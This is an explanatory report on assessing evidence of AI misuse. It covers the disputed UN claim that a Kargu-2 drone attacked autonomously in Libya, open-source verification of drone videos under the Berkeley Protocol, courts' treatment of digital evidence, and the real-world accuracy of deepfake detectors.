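The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until there is a target, then dives and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with machine vision, according to an article in The Verge reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Because the drone has both modes, investigators can't tell from its airframe which one an attacker used.

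In the spring of 2020, Libya's UN-recognised Government of National Accord went on the offensive against Haftar with extensive Turkish help. In paragraph 63 of its 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It named two possible attackers, either the larger armed drones that pilots fly from the ground or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", among which it included other loitering munitions. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

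Much of the later confusion comes from the word "or". On a literal reading, piloted drones could have carried out all of these attacks. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd way to describe a weapon acting alone, although the panel may only have meant that the attackers were far away.

The sentence about programming covers a category of weapons, with the Kargu-2 as the example. The panel's tables list only one other loitering munition for the government's side, the Harpy, a much older Israeli design that homes in on radar signals and needs no operator after launch. "Fire, forget and find" describes the Harpy rather well. If the panel had the Harpy partly in mind, the sentence could be accurate without describing anything new, since weapons that find and attack radars without an operator have existed for decades.

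Even for the Kargu-2, attacking without a data link could mean several things:

- The crew enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there and explodes.
- The operator picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on it after the link drops.
- The crew launches the drone towards an area, and software searches for a target and chooses one.

The word "find" suggests the last of these, but "capability" describes what a weapon can do. The panel didn't write that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target on any particular occasion, and it gave no date, place, unit or victim for a Kargu-2 attack.

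The report also did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anybody. Paragraph 64 described the piloted and autonomous weapons as an effective combination against Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. In the sentence "These suffered significant casualties", "these" refers to the Pantsirs, so the casualties are missile trucks. Some crews presumably died too, but that is a guess.

### What the sentences rest on

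The panel attached its reference to annex 30, a one-page infographic on the Kargu-2, to the drone's name. The sentence about programming has no reference of its own. The only other source is footnote 43, which the panel hung on the heading of the whole passage, six paragraphs about how Turkish weapons changed the war. The footnote lists:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by the UN mission in Libya
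- two think-tank papers on Turkey's intervention
- the panel's own continuing analysis
- social media commentary.

Nobody outside the panel can match these sources to particular claims. The term "confidential military sources" could cover an officer who set up the drones, watched them leave and knew exactly what the software was allowed to do, or one who knew only what STM advertised in a sales presentation. The panel could have linked sources to claims more closely, as it did in the next sentence, about a Turkish jamming system. That sentence has its own footnote, although the footnote reads only "Confidential source".

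The circumstances make autonomous use plausible but do little to show that it happened. Electronic jamming was heavy in this campaign, and a force that expects to lose its radio links has a good reason to use weapons that don't need them. The panel also had contacts it couldn't name, and it described the programming more definitely than one would expect if its only source were a brochure.

The panel's job probably explains why the evidence is so thin. The passage is in the chapter on the arms embargo, where the panel had to show that weapons had reached Libya and who had sent them. The panel recorded the transfer of the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible. Transferring a drone breaches an embargo whether the drone is flown by hand or flies itself, so no finding depended on which mode was used. The six paragraphs are background, and perhaps nobody checked them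 closely. The panel dated the announcement of the government's offensive to 27 March in these paragraphs, but elsewhere in the report it dated the start of the offensive to 23 March.

When the panel did need to prove something, it gave its level of confidence and the type of evidence it had. It wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka, was "probably" in use, and its table lists a ">80 per cent confidence level based on wreckage imagery". The word "probably" appears in the same paragraph as the statement about autonomous weapons, which the panel did not hedge.

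The panel was even more careful with ships. It drew up twelve indicators of arms smuggling, such as switching off the tracking signal, changing the ship's name or stacking containers along the deck to hide the cargo. It required several of these before treating a vessel as suspicious, reported how many each ship met, and separated "confirmed" violations from "highly probable" ones.

The case of the *Bana*, a cargo ship with ten indicators, shows what "confirmed" involved, because the finding would stand even if an outsider rejected any one piece of the evidence. The ship left the Turkish port of Mersin on 24 January 2020, supposedly for Tunisia, and its tracking signal disappeared for two and a half days. A fuel receipt put it in Tripoli on 29 January. Three crew members told the Italian authorities that they had carried military vehicles and ten Turkish soldiers, and photographs taken on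 board show a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun.

A similar list of evidence for autonomy might include a wreck with no radio receiver, jamming at the place and time of the attack, target-recognition software on the drone's computer, a crew member's testimony, and a control-station log with no attack command. For the Kargu-2, the panel published evidence of jamming at most, and only for the campaign in general.

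The panel also seems not to have asked the manufacturer, STM, which is missing from the lists of companies it wrote to. The panel wrote twice to the Turkish government's defence procurement agency, the Presidency of Defence Industries, and recorded no reply to either letter. Turkey itself received 19 letters over the two periods and answered seven. The lists don't give the letters' subjects, so some of them may have mentioned the drone.

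### How it became the first autonomous killing

The report is dated 8 March 2021 and drew little attention at first. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* credits the first press coverage to Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling. By the end of May, the story was widely reported.

The headline of Steve Trimble's piece for Aviation Week, "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode", was stronger than the article, which opened by saying that a drone "may have" done so. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) stated as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, then said in the next sentence that this would be the first known killing of its kind "if confirmed". The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* kept the word "may" but added that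 nobody had instructed the drones to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's word "programmed".

Shortened quotations did more damage. Axios quoted the panel as writing that soldiers were "hunted down and ... engaged", omitting the word "remotely". Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* cut a different part, saying that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The ellipsis replaces the piloted drones and the word "or", so the quotation gives only one of the panel's two possible attackers. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) printed the whole phrase but dated the drone's likely use to March 2020, a date the panel never gave for it.

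Retelling also turned the panel's general statements into a single event. The panel wrote about convoys and retreating troops over a campaign of weeks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote that Kargu-2 drones struck "a column" of Haftar's forces retreating from Tripoli, and called this an "incident" that the UN had described. A reader could easily take UNIDIR's version as a second UN source, but it was based on the same paragraph that everyone else used.

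In one of the more sceptical articles, published by The Verge on 3 June 2021, James Vincent pointed out that the panel had never written outright that the drones killed people. But in the text that the ICRC reprinted, he also took the "significant casualties" to be Haftar's forces, when the panel was writing about air defence systems. A Utrecht University page makes a similar mistake when it objects that the wording leaves unclear which weapon caused "the casualties". Lawyers were more cautious. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) discusses a "possible use" and notes that the panel had not stated for certain that anyone died.

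All these accounts go back to two sentences written by six people. A later article adds evidence only if its author found another source, such as a fighter who was there or a dated photograph of a wreck.

### The denials

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* opens by reporting that STM denied the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya. That denial disputes only the third element of the claim, because the drone could have the capability without having used it there. According to the headline, STM denied the capability itself, which would dispute the second element and contradict the panel's description of the weapon.

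Ismail Demir, who ran the procurement agency the panel had written to, gave a fuller answer. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "In our system, issuing the final order works very clearly." He added that the Turkish armed forces had a mechanism that left no ambiguity. That may well be true, but the panel was making a slightly different charge, about weapons in the service of Libyan government forces backed by Turkish advisers. Turkish military procedure settles the matter only if Turkish crews were flying the drones or the Libyans followed the same rules.

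Demir described the rules, but a few control-station recordings of people flying Kargu-2s in Libya in the spring of 2020 would have been better evidence, even though they wouldn't have covered every flight. TurDef made one fair point, that the allegation came from people whose names the panel kept confidential.

Some specialists doubted the story from the start. Utrecht University names Ulrike Franke, a drone researcher at the European Council on Foreign Relations, among those who disagreed with the media's reading. These specialists had no inside information either, but they could see how little the panel had written.

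The panel has done little in public to clear this up. One of its two corrections to the 2021 report, issued on 18 May, just before the story spread widely, replaced a table row about letters to Italy. The summary of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022) discusses cheap consumer drones that armed groups adapt for fighting, but does not mention autonomous weapons. A summary is short and the fighting had subsided, so the omission isn't a retraction, but the summary also doesn't provide the confirmation that Axios and Al-Monitor were waiting for.

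### The claim, element by element

The claim that spread in 2021 was roughly that a Kargu-2, acting on its own, hunted down and killed retreating soldiers in Libya.

| Claim element | Best published support | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The panel's general account of drone attacks on convoys and retreating troops | Good for drone attacks in general; weak for an attack by a Kargu-2, and weaker still for a death |
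| AI involvement | The recorded transfer of the drone, which can steer by machine vision | Fairly good |
| What the AI did | One sentence about a category of weapons, with no source of its own | Unproven |
| Who used it | The panel's account of Libyan government forces with Turkish equipment and advisers | Fairly good for the side; nothing on the unit or the operator |
| What difference it made | The panel's view that Turkish technology as a whole decided the campaign | No evidence for the Kargu-2 |

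The last row has received too little attention. The panel credited Turkey's success to frigates, air defence guns, howitzers, rocket launchers, jamming, intelligence and piloted drones, as well as loitering munitions. Haftar's forces would probably have retreated from Tripoli even without the Kargu-2.

A fair report of the evidence would be that Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, and that a UN panel, relying on sources it didn't identify, described such weapons as programmed to attack without a link to an operator. Autonomous attacks may have happened. Nobody has published enough to show that one did. (An incident database entry on the case has to decide how much of this to record.)

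### AI computers in drones from Ukraine

Wreckage from the war in Ukraine has given investigators better evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a description of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and its parts. The drone carried a small Chinese computer, the Leetop A203, built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, which engineers often use to run image-recognition software on robots. The agency concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

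A computer like that is strong evidence of the second claim element, because it is expensive to put in a weapon that will blow itself up and a simple remote-controlled drone doesn't need one. But the agency's analysis suggests it could also have been used for navigation. The V2U had only one satellite-navigation module, which jamming could easily defeat, so the agency thought the drone probably found its way by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground. A drone that used the Nvidia module only for navigation and left the choice of target to a pilot would have the same list of parts.

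To go further, investigators need the drone's software. A trained recognition model would show what the drone could pick out, perhaps tanks but not people. The mission settings would show whether its crew had allowed it to attack without confirmation, and a flight log might show what it did. Investigators would have to copy the drive before switching the computer on, because a running computer can overwrite its records. They would also have to publish a hash so that others could check the copy. It would also help if a laboratory outside Ukraine examined the same drive, since the agency belongs to one side in the war.

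The buyer of a drone's computer is harder to trace than the buyer of a missile. The manufacturer of the mortar bomb from Serbia could confirm who received it, but a small commercial computer may pass through several resellers, and its manufacturer may not know that it ended up in a drone.

The computers that survive are also a biased sample. A drone that hits its target tends to destroy its own drive, so the best-preserved records will mostly come from drones that crashed, ran out of power or failed to explode. Investigators can learn from those records what the software was able to do, but they will usually lack an intact log from a drone that killed somebody.

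## Open-source images, video and posts

Open-source investigation uses material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as online video, posts and satellite images. This may be the only evidence available when investigators can't visit the site of a strike. Even when a drone destroys its own records, its camera may already have sent video to a screen on the ground, and armed forces often post such clips.

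### The Berkeley Protocol

The main manual for this work is OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol. The project began in 2009, when the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, started bringing together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists. The drafters later held workshops and more than 150 consultations. An advance version came out in 2020, and OHCHR published the final edition in 2022. It is available in the UN's six official languages. The protocol is modeled on two older UN manuals, one on investigating suspicious deaths and the other on documenting torture.

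No court has to follow the protocol, but it fills a gap in the rules of the international criminal courts. Karnavas writes in *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence* that these rules contain general principles of evidence but don't regulate admissibility in detail. Judges normally adopt their own guidelines for each case. The protocol doesn't recommend particular software, so that it stays useful as tools change.

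### Six steps, with a drone video

In the invented example of the drone strike on the pickup truck, an account supporting the northern brigade might post a 40-second clip the next day, apparently from the drone's nose camera. The clip shows a road from above. A box labelled "LOCK" appears around a pickup, the truck grows until it fills the frame, and the picture turns to noise. The caption reads "Our AI picks its own targets."

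OHCHR divides the work on such a clip into six steps:

1. **Online inquiry.** Investigators search with a written question and a list of terms in every relevant language, and they monitor accounts that have proved useful. They record any assumption as an assumption.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** Before saving the clip, they ask whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable, whether it may soon disappear, whether the file is safe to download and what legal duties come with holding it.
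3. **Collection.** They capture the clip and the page around it.
4. **Preservation.** They keep an untouched original and work only on copies. The usual advice is at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.
5. **Verification.** They test the source, the file and the content.
6. **Investigative analysis.** They compare the clip with other material, map it against other incidents and draw conclusions.

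In practice the steps form a cycle. For example, a shop sign found during verification becomes a new search term. The order can also change when time is short. If a clip is likely to disappear, OHCHR tells investigators to save the most reliable version they know of and look for a better one afterwards. Graphic footage is among the most likely to disappear, because it often breaks a platform's rules, and among the most useful for proving a crime.

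#### What to save with the clip

OHCHR's minimum for use in court is the web address, the page's source code and a screenshot of the full page with the date and time. It is also good practice to keep the video file, its metadata (data about the file, such as the upload time and the uploader's ID), the comments, the name of the person who collected it, the IP address of the computer they used, and a hash value.

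Comments are easy to overlook. If someone asked under the drone clip who flew it and the account replied "our best pilot", that reply would be stronger evidence than the caption because it contradicts the account's own boast.

The hash serves the same purpose here as in Altmann's black-box scheme. The investigator records the code at collection, and two years later a defence expert can compute it again from the stored file. If the two codes match, the file has not changed. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file.

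The check is only as reliable as the record of the original hash. Someone who can alter both the file and the log can change the file and record a new hash to match, so it helps to leave a copy of the original hash with an outsider. People can also mistake a mismatch for tampering. Platforms convert videos when users upload them, so the same clip on two sites will normally have different hashes.

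### Source, file and content

OHCHR first checks the source: who posted the clip, what else they have posted, whether they seem to be in the country, who funds them and how soon after the event they posted. Investigators can authenticate a clip without knowing its author, so an anonymous upload can still be useful. Vague claims, such as "Our AI picks its own targets" with no reference to a particular strike, deserve more suspicion because they are harder to disprove.

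The technical check is for signs that somebody altered the file. Metadata may give the device, the creation date and any edits, but platforms often strip or replace it during conversion, and what remains can mislead. For example, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, Russia asserted that a video in the case was fabricated because its metadata carried a date before the crash. *Post Mortem Of Russia's Claim That Crucial MH17 Video Evidence Was Falsified* (2020), by Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from open sources, traces the early date to a glitch in Google's conversion software that set timestamps about 24 hours too early. Until 2019, every video uploaded to YouTube on 17 July 2014 carried the date 16 July.

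That is a good rebuttal because anyone could have tested it on videos unrelated to the crash. A cooking video from the same day, for example, would have shown the same wrong date. It also helped that Bellingcat's investigator Christo Grozev had written about the bug the day after the crash, years before Russia's claim.

Investigators check the content by comparing the scene with facts they can establish separately, such as the weather that day or the position of a building. They also ask whether the clip is complete and internally consistent, and whether other evidence supports it.

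### What the drone clip can show

Geolocation means working out where somebody filmed a scene. In the drone clip, the bend in the road, a water tower and the spacing of the houses might match one spot on a satellite image. Three or four features in the right arrangement can be enough to identify the location. The result would tie the clip to the road where the three men died, or show that it was old footage from a different war.

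Shadows help with the time. If an 8-metre utility pole casts an 8-metre shadow, then

tan(height of the sun) = 8 ÷ 8 = 1

so the sun stood 45° above the horizon. At 35° north on the March equinox, that happens about two hours before solar noon and again two hours after it. The direction of the shadow shows which. Measuring the shadow 10% too long would move the afternoon estimate by about 18 minutes, which is usually tolerable.

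Shadows are less useful for establishing dates. The sun follows almost the same path in late September as in late March, so a pole would cast almost the same shadow six months later. To establish the date, investigators need something that changed, such as crops, roadworks or a house that appears intact in one satellite image and burnt in the next.

The flight path gives the drone's speed. A drone that passes two landmarks 120 metres apart in four seconds is flying at 108 kilometres an hour, which rules out some models. The path may also show whether a person or software was steering. A human pilot tends to overshoot and correct, while tracking software usually produces a smoother dive.

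None of this establishes the third element of the claim, what the AI did. For that, the clip would have to show which of the three arrangements was in use, and a drone's hardware is often consistent with all three.

| In the clip | Pilot steers to the end | Pilot picks, software steers | Software picks and steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the truck | Possible, if the software only labels what it sees | Expected | Expected |
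| A smooth dive | Possible with a skilled pilot | Expected | Expected |
| A pointer moves to the truck before "LOCK" appears | Possible | Expected | Hard to explain |
| The dive starts 0.12 seconds after the truck first comes into view | Almost impossible | Possible, if the pilot picked the truck earlier | Expected |

A box around the target in drone footage is nearly worthless as evidence that software picked the target, though most viewers would take it as proof. If a box appears in nine out of ten clips whether a pilot or the software picked the target, seeing one doesn't change the odds that the software did. The graphics may not come from the drone at all, since anyone with editing software can add a box and the word "LOCK" afterwards.

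The timing in the last row is better evidence. At 25 frames a second, 0.12 seconds is three frames, and a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light. But if the truck had driven under some trees, the pilot could have picked it before it went in, and the software could have found it again when it came out. Whoever posted the clip chose where it starts, and a 40-second clip that starts at the trees would look exactly like an autonomous attack.

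The video's existence is also a clue. The drone blew up, so unless its storage drive survived, it must have sent the footage to the ground by radio or cable before impact, and somebody could have been watching. That doesn't prove that the viewer could send commands back, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the drone was searching for targets autonomously and out of contact.

Video can show human control more easily than its absence. A pointer that wanders across the screen and stops on the truck would almost prove that a pilot was in control. To show that no one was, investigators would need the full recording from before launch, the meaning of every symbol on the display and preferably the control station's log. With only the clip, they could fairly report that a drone, apparently with tracking software, hit a pickup at this bend at about two in the afternoon, and that a supporter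 of the brigade said AI chose the target.

### How courts have treated images and posts

MH17 is probably the best-known criminal case in which judges relied heavily on photographs and videos of a weapon. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, all in their absence, and acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the judges had "no doubt whatsoever" that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi hit the aircraft, killing all 298 people on board. They relied on:

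- photographs of a smoke trail
- photographs and videos of the Buk launcher on its way in and out
- satellite images
- intercepted telephone calls and data from phone masts
- a protected witness.

These sources could fail in different ways. A forger who altered a video of the launcher would still have had to make it consistent with the phone mast records.

The smoke-trail photographs were easier to verify because investigators had the original camera. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech day 2* (2021) describes a resident who heard two explosions and photographed the trail from his balcony with his Nikon. He later gave investigators the camera and its memory card. The metadata dated his two pictures to 16:25:41 and 16:25:48. The Netherlands Forensic Institute found no sign of manipulation and confirmed that the photo files were in consecutive order, two checks it could not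 have made with only a copy from social media. A camera's clock can be wrong, but an unbroken sequence of files makes it harder to insert a picture from another day.

Open-source researchers also investigated who was responsible. The BBC's *MH17* reports that Bellingcat went through posts by 200 soldiers to confirm the identities and roles of many members of a Russian anti-aircraft brigade, then shared its findings with Dutch prosecutors. A soldier's posts can place him in a unit without showing what he did at a given time. The judges draw a similar distinction in the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, where they address what caused the crash before considering whether the accused had a criminal role in it.

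For claims about AI, the case is encouraging about proving what happened and who used the system, but much less so about proving what the system did. A video of a launcher on a road can't show what the crew saw on their screens, and a claim that software chose a target depends on that kind of fact.

Other courts have handled digital material badly. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* lists cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found against states for this. In a Moldovan case about alleged ill-treatment during a search, the authorities never obtained the original video and used an incomplete copy that somebody might have manipulated. In a Turkish case, the domestic courts didn't adequately explain why sharing two photographs on social media amounted to supporting a terrorist organisation. Even genuine photographs might not support that conclusion. In a Hungarian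 case, the court ignored comments that gave a post its context. OHCHR wants investigators to save such comments.

International courts offer limited precedent. OHCHR cites an interactive display of sites in Timbuktu that prosecutors used at the International Criminal Court against Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who had directed attacks on the city's shrines. But he pleaded guilty, so the defence had little reason to challenge the display.

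The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) summarize international judges' decisions on digital evidence. They draw almost entirely on selected judgments and case documents up to December 2021, with a few domestic cases, and state in their introduction that they do not attempt to set out current best practice. A lawyer can use them to find out how a tribunal treated a disputed video, but they are a poor guide to a video that AI might have made, because the decisions were made before such videos were common.

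### Guidelines for people on the ground

Villagers and local activists usually reach a strike site long before any court does. *Documenting International Crimes and Human Rights Violations for Criminal Accountability Purposes* (2022) is a guide for them. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, wrote it with an EU network of war crimes investigators and the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court after civil society groups asked for guidance.

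Eurojust tells groups not to switch on a device that is off, and not to enter a crime scene except in rare circumstances and with trained people. Groups should generally avoid taking detailed accounts from witnesses, but they can note what a person could speak about and how to reach them, so that an official investigator can do the full interview. Repeated interviews can harm the witness and produce small inconsistencies that a defence lawyer will later find.

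Filming is different, because a scene can change within hours. Eurojust recommends:

- starting with a wide view, then moving to the middle distance and then to details such as serial numbers
- placing a ruler beside an object before photographing it
- filming all the way round, without a break if possible
- stating the place, date and time aloud, if it is safe
- computing a hash of the original and editing only copies.

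Ten minutes of such footage might establish the drone strike better than the brigade's clip. It could show the truck, the wreckage beside it and the water tower behind it in one shot, which would make the location hard to dispute, but it wouldn't show who chose the truck as the target.

Online material is also urgent, and here Eurojust asks for the same minimum as OHCHR: the address, the source code and a dated capture of the page. (The guidelines twice write "hashtag" where they mean a hash value. A volunteer who took that literally would label the file and leave it with no protection at all.)

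#### The risk to people in the picture

Data such as GPS coordinates helps to authenticate a video, but it can also endanger the person who filmed it by leading soldiers to the location. Eurojust therefore asks people to consider whether it is safe to switch on automatic location and whether to embed the author's details, and not to film at all if filming is unsafe.

Consent has limits as well. Eurojust wants it to be informed, voluntary, explicit and renewed as the work continues. People can withdraw permission to share their information only before it is shared, and the defence may see it in a trial. Most people who appear in clips already online were never asked for consent. OHCHR therefore tells investigators to consider omitting or redacting details that could harm people, even when those details are already public. For example, an exact geolocation of the truck's last journey might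 identify the house it left that morning.

### Whose harm gets filmed

Posted material is a biased sample of what happens in a war. OHCHR warns that people without phones, good internet connections or schooling post less, and that some groups are "doubly invisible" because several disadvantages overlap. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not write about sexual violence. Crimes committed indoors leave less video than evictions in the street.

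Drone footage has an extra bias, since the attacker usually records it and decides what to publish. A brigade that wants to impress donors or frighten its enemies will post successful strikes, but has no reason to post footage of a drone locking on to a tractor or flying into a tree. A researcher who estimated the accuracy of AI targeting from such clips would greatly overestimate it.

Deletions distort the record further because they remove both the material and the means of checking it. By the time Bellingcat answered Russia's claim about the MH17 video, the YouTube upload that seemed to be in dispute was no longer available.

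Investigators add biases of their own. Somebody who searches for "AI drone strike" will find posts by people who already believe that AI was involved. OHCHR recommends choosing keywords based on more than one theory of the case and listing what would count as exonerating evidence. It also relies heavily on investigators being aware of their biases, which seems optimistic. A stronger precaution would be to give the clip to a second analyst without the caption and ask what it shows. If that analyst describes a drone hitting a truck and doesn't mention autonomy, the claim that AI was involved came from the caption.

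### When AI made the video

The cover of the Berkeley Protocol is a fake satellite image that an artist made with AI. The protocol's verification chapter tells investigators to test whether somebody has altered or manipulated a file, but it has no separate procedure for scenes that never happened.

Geolocation used to be a fairly good defence against fakes because it was hard to invent a scene that matched a real road. A forger can now start from a real photograph of the road. To illustrate the effect, suppose that 90% of genuine clips and 5% of fakes pass a geolocation check. A pass then multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 18, which raises an even chance to about 95%. If half of the fakes pass, the multiplier drops to 1.8, and a pass raises an even chance to only about 64%.

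More reliable checks use evidence outside the file, such as the original camera, a second video shot from another angle by an unconnected person, or damage visible in a satellite image the next day. Each would make forgery harder. For the drone clip, a villager's shaky phone video of the same dive would be better evidence than any analysis of the pixels.

Some groups now send difficult files to specialists. WITNESS is an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Its *Reality Check* describes the organisation's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which since 2023 has connected journalists, human rights defenders and fact-checkers with experts in media forensics and detecting AI-made material. In 2026 WITNESS began adapting the scheme for Brazil's October elections with local fact-checkers and forensic experts. This approach seems sensible, as few investigators can run forensic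 tests themselves. But someone has to be suspicious enough to ask for help, so a fake that fits what everyone expects may never reach an expert.

#### Investigators' own AI tools

Under OHCHR rules, investigators who use AI themselves should record the name and version of any automated monitoring tool and what they typed into it, process only working copies, and watch for bias in deep-learning software. Identifying a person from their face or walk requires a trained forensic expert.

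A tool's risk depends on whether someone can check its output. If a chatbot suggests that a road is outside a particular town, an investigator can compare the clip with satellite images and discard the suggestion if it is wrong. AI enhancement is more dangerous because a tool that sharpens a blurred drone may fill in the rotors and casing of a drone model in its training data, and the investigator could then identify a weapon that was never in the footage. Increasing the contrast only makes existing differences easier to see, and when Dutch prosecutors showed the court a smoke-trail photograph altered in this way, they also showed the ordinary version.

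Translations need the same care. In the drone clip, the only direct support for autonomy is the caption, whose meaning depends on one verb that a fluent speaker could check in a minute. If the original word could mean either "picks" or "locks on to", a machine translation might turn a boast about tracking into a claim that the drone chose whom to kill.

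## Forensic tests for AI-generated media

Sometimes the alleged misuse of AI is the recording itself. Suppose that a week after the invented drone strike, a voice message circulates in which the northern brigade's commander orders his men to leave nobody alive on that road. He says his enemies made it with AI. The message is either a deepfake (synthetic media that imitates a real person) made to frame him or, if he is lying, possibly the best available evidence of a war crime.

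Investigators can run software that estimates whether AI made a file, look for details that don't fit, or check for data about the file's origin. These methods mostly test whether AI was involved, which is the second claim element, and rarely reveal who made a fake. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, phone calls using a clone of President Biden's voice urged voters not to vote. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that researchers ran the clip through a detector from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and found it very likely that the company's own tools had made it. The public learned who made the clip only because a magician admitted to NBC News that he had, and said that a political consultant had paid him.

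### Statistical detectors

Developers build a detector by training a model on real and AI-made files to tell them apart. The model gives each new file a score, and the user treats anything above a chosen threshold as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the detector makes each kind of error.

A positive result means that the file resembles the fakes in the training data more than it resembles the real files. The resemblance can have an innocent cause. In a court case against protesters in Georgia, a video came up as AI-generated because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area, as Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report. Human experts recognised ordinary editing and overruled the software. (Courts have their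 own rules on alleged deepfakes.)

A negative result means only that the detection software didn't find the patterns it had learned. The software can miss audio from a newer generator, which may leave different patterns, or from a human impersonator, who leaves none. So when a leaked call seemed to show a Georgian cleric withdrawing his support for the protests, fact-checkers asked both whether AI had made the audio and whether the cleric was the speaker. Voice comparison can help identify a speaker by measuring how far a clip departs from verified recordings of that person. It suits a president with hours of speeches online, but it doesn't work for people with little or no public audio, such as a local journalist in Venezuela mentioned in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025).

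### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, speculates that good proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and video from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool the detectors. In *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), a WITNESS interview about a Red Cross report, Sam Gregory, then head of WITNESS, put the figure at 85–90% in the best circumstances, meaning high-quality files in a major language, which few people in a war zone can supply.

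Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector gets 100% and a coin toss gets 50%. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Losing half its AUC would leave a nearly perfect detector close to a coin toss. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that most of the university, government and industry detectors it tested did badly on political deepfakes from social platforms.

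Compression accounts for part of the drop. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on AI-generated videos of people, first uncompressed and then heavily compressed, as a clip might be after several rounds of sharing. On one set of videos the average AUC fell from 68.4% to 45.4%, slightly worse than chance. On two others it fell from 68.9% to 61.1% and from 63.0% to 50.5%. The detectors that did best on uncompressed videos lost the most, because they relied on fine traces that compression erases. Laboratory rankings are therefore a poor guide for choosing a tool to test a file from a messaging app.

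Audio detectors can also fail on re-recorded sound. *AUDDT* (2025) tested a speech detector that was more than 90% accurate on standard datasets but only 8.7% accurate on a set of replay attacks, in which someone plays audio through a loudspeaker and records it again. Investigators receive re-recorded files like these. In 2025, WITNESS received an alleged WhatsApp conversation with Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, as a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device.

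The evidence on how well detectors work across languages is more mixed. *AT-ADD* (2026) compared audio detectors across 58 languages using macro-F1, a score that gives real and fake clips equal weight. The five best systems averaged 81.7% on languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8% on those with at least 1,000. The best system scored 90.2% and 91.8%, so a good detector can do almost as well on languages with little training data. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. Both did noticeably worse on unfamiliar languages at first, especially French and Hindi. With longer training, the one built on a multilingual speech model did well on most of them.

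Still, these were benchmark clips. When *ML-ITW* (2026) tested multilingual audio from social media, accuracy fell sharply, though some languages had few samples. Language also limits human reviewers. Wojciak and anlen describe experts who didn't know the local language, so they had to rely on the software alone and couldn't notice a false alarm.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector can be good and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Take one that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, which roughly matches Microsoft's hopeful figure. A human rights group runs it over 10,000 clips from a war, and 2% of them are fake:

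- The detector flags 190 of the 200 fakes.
- It also flags 490 of the 9,800 real clips.
- Of its 680 alarms, 190 are right, or about 28%.

If the group deleted every flagged clip, it would lose 490 genuine clips to remove 190 fakes. The 9,320 clips that pass are much safer, since only 10 are fake, but 98% of the archive was genuine before the test.

The share of fakes is higher among files that somebody already suspects. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that confirmed or suspected AI claims made up 24% of the fact checks that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published during the study period. The table uses that figure as a rough estimate of the share of fakes among the files a fact-checker receives, and assumes a hypothetical detector that is less accurate because the files are poor quality.

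| Share of files that are fake | Correct alarms if the detector catches 95% of fakes and flags 5% of real files | Correct alarms if it catches 70% and flags 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 5% |
| 24% | 86% | 47% |
| 50% | 95% | 74% |

In the archive of 10,000 clips, if a second, equally accurate and independent detector also flagged a clip, the chance that the clip was fake would rise from 28% to 88%. But two detectors trained on similar data may not be independent, because they tend to misclassify the same compressed clips.

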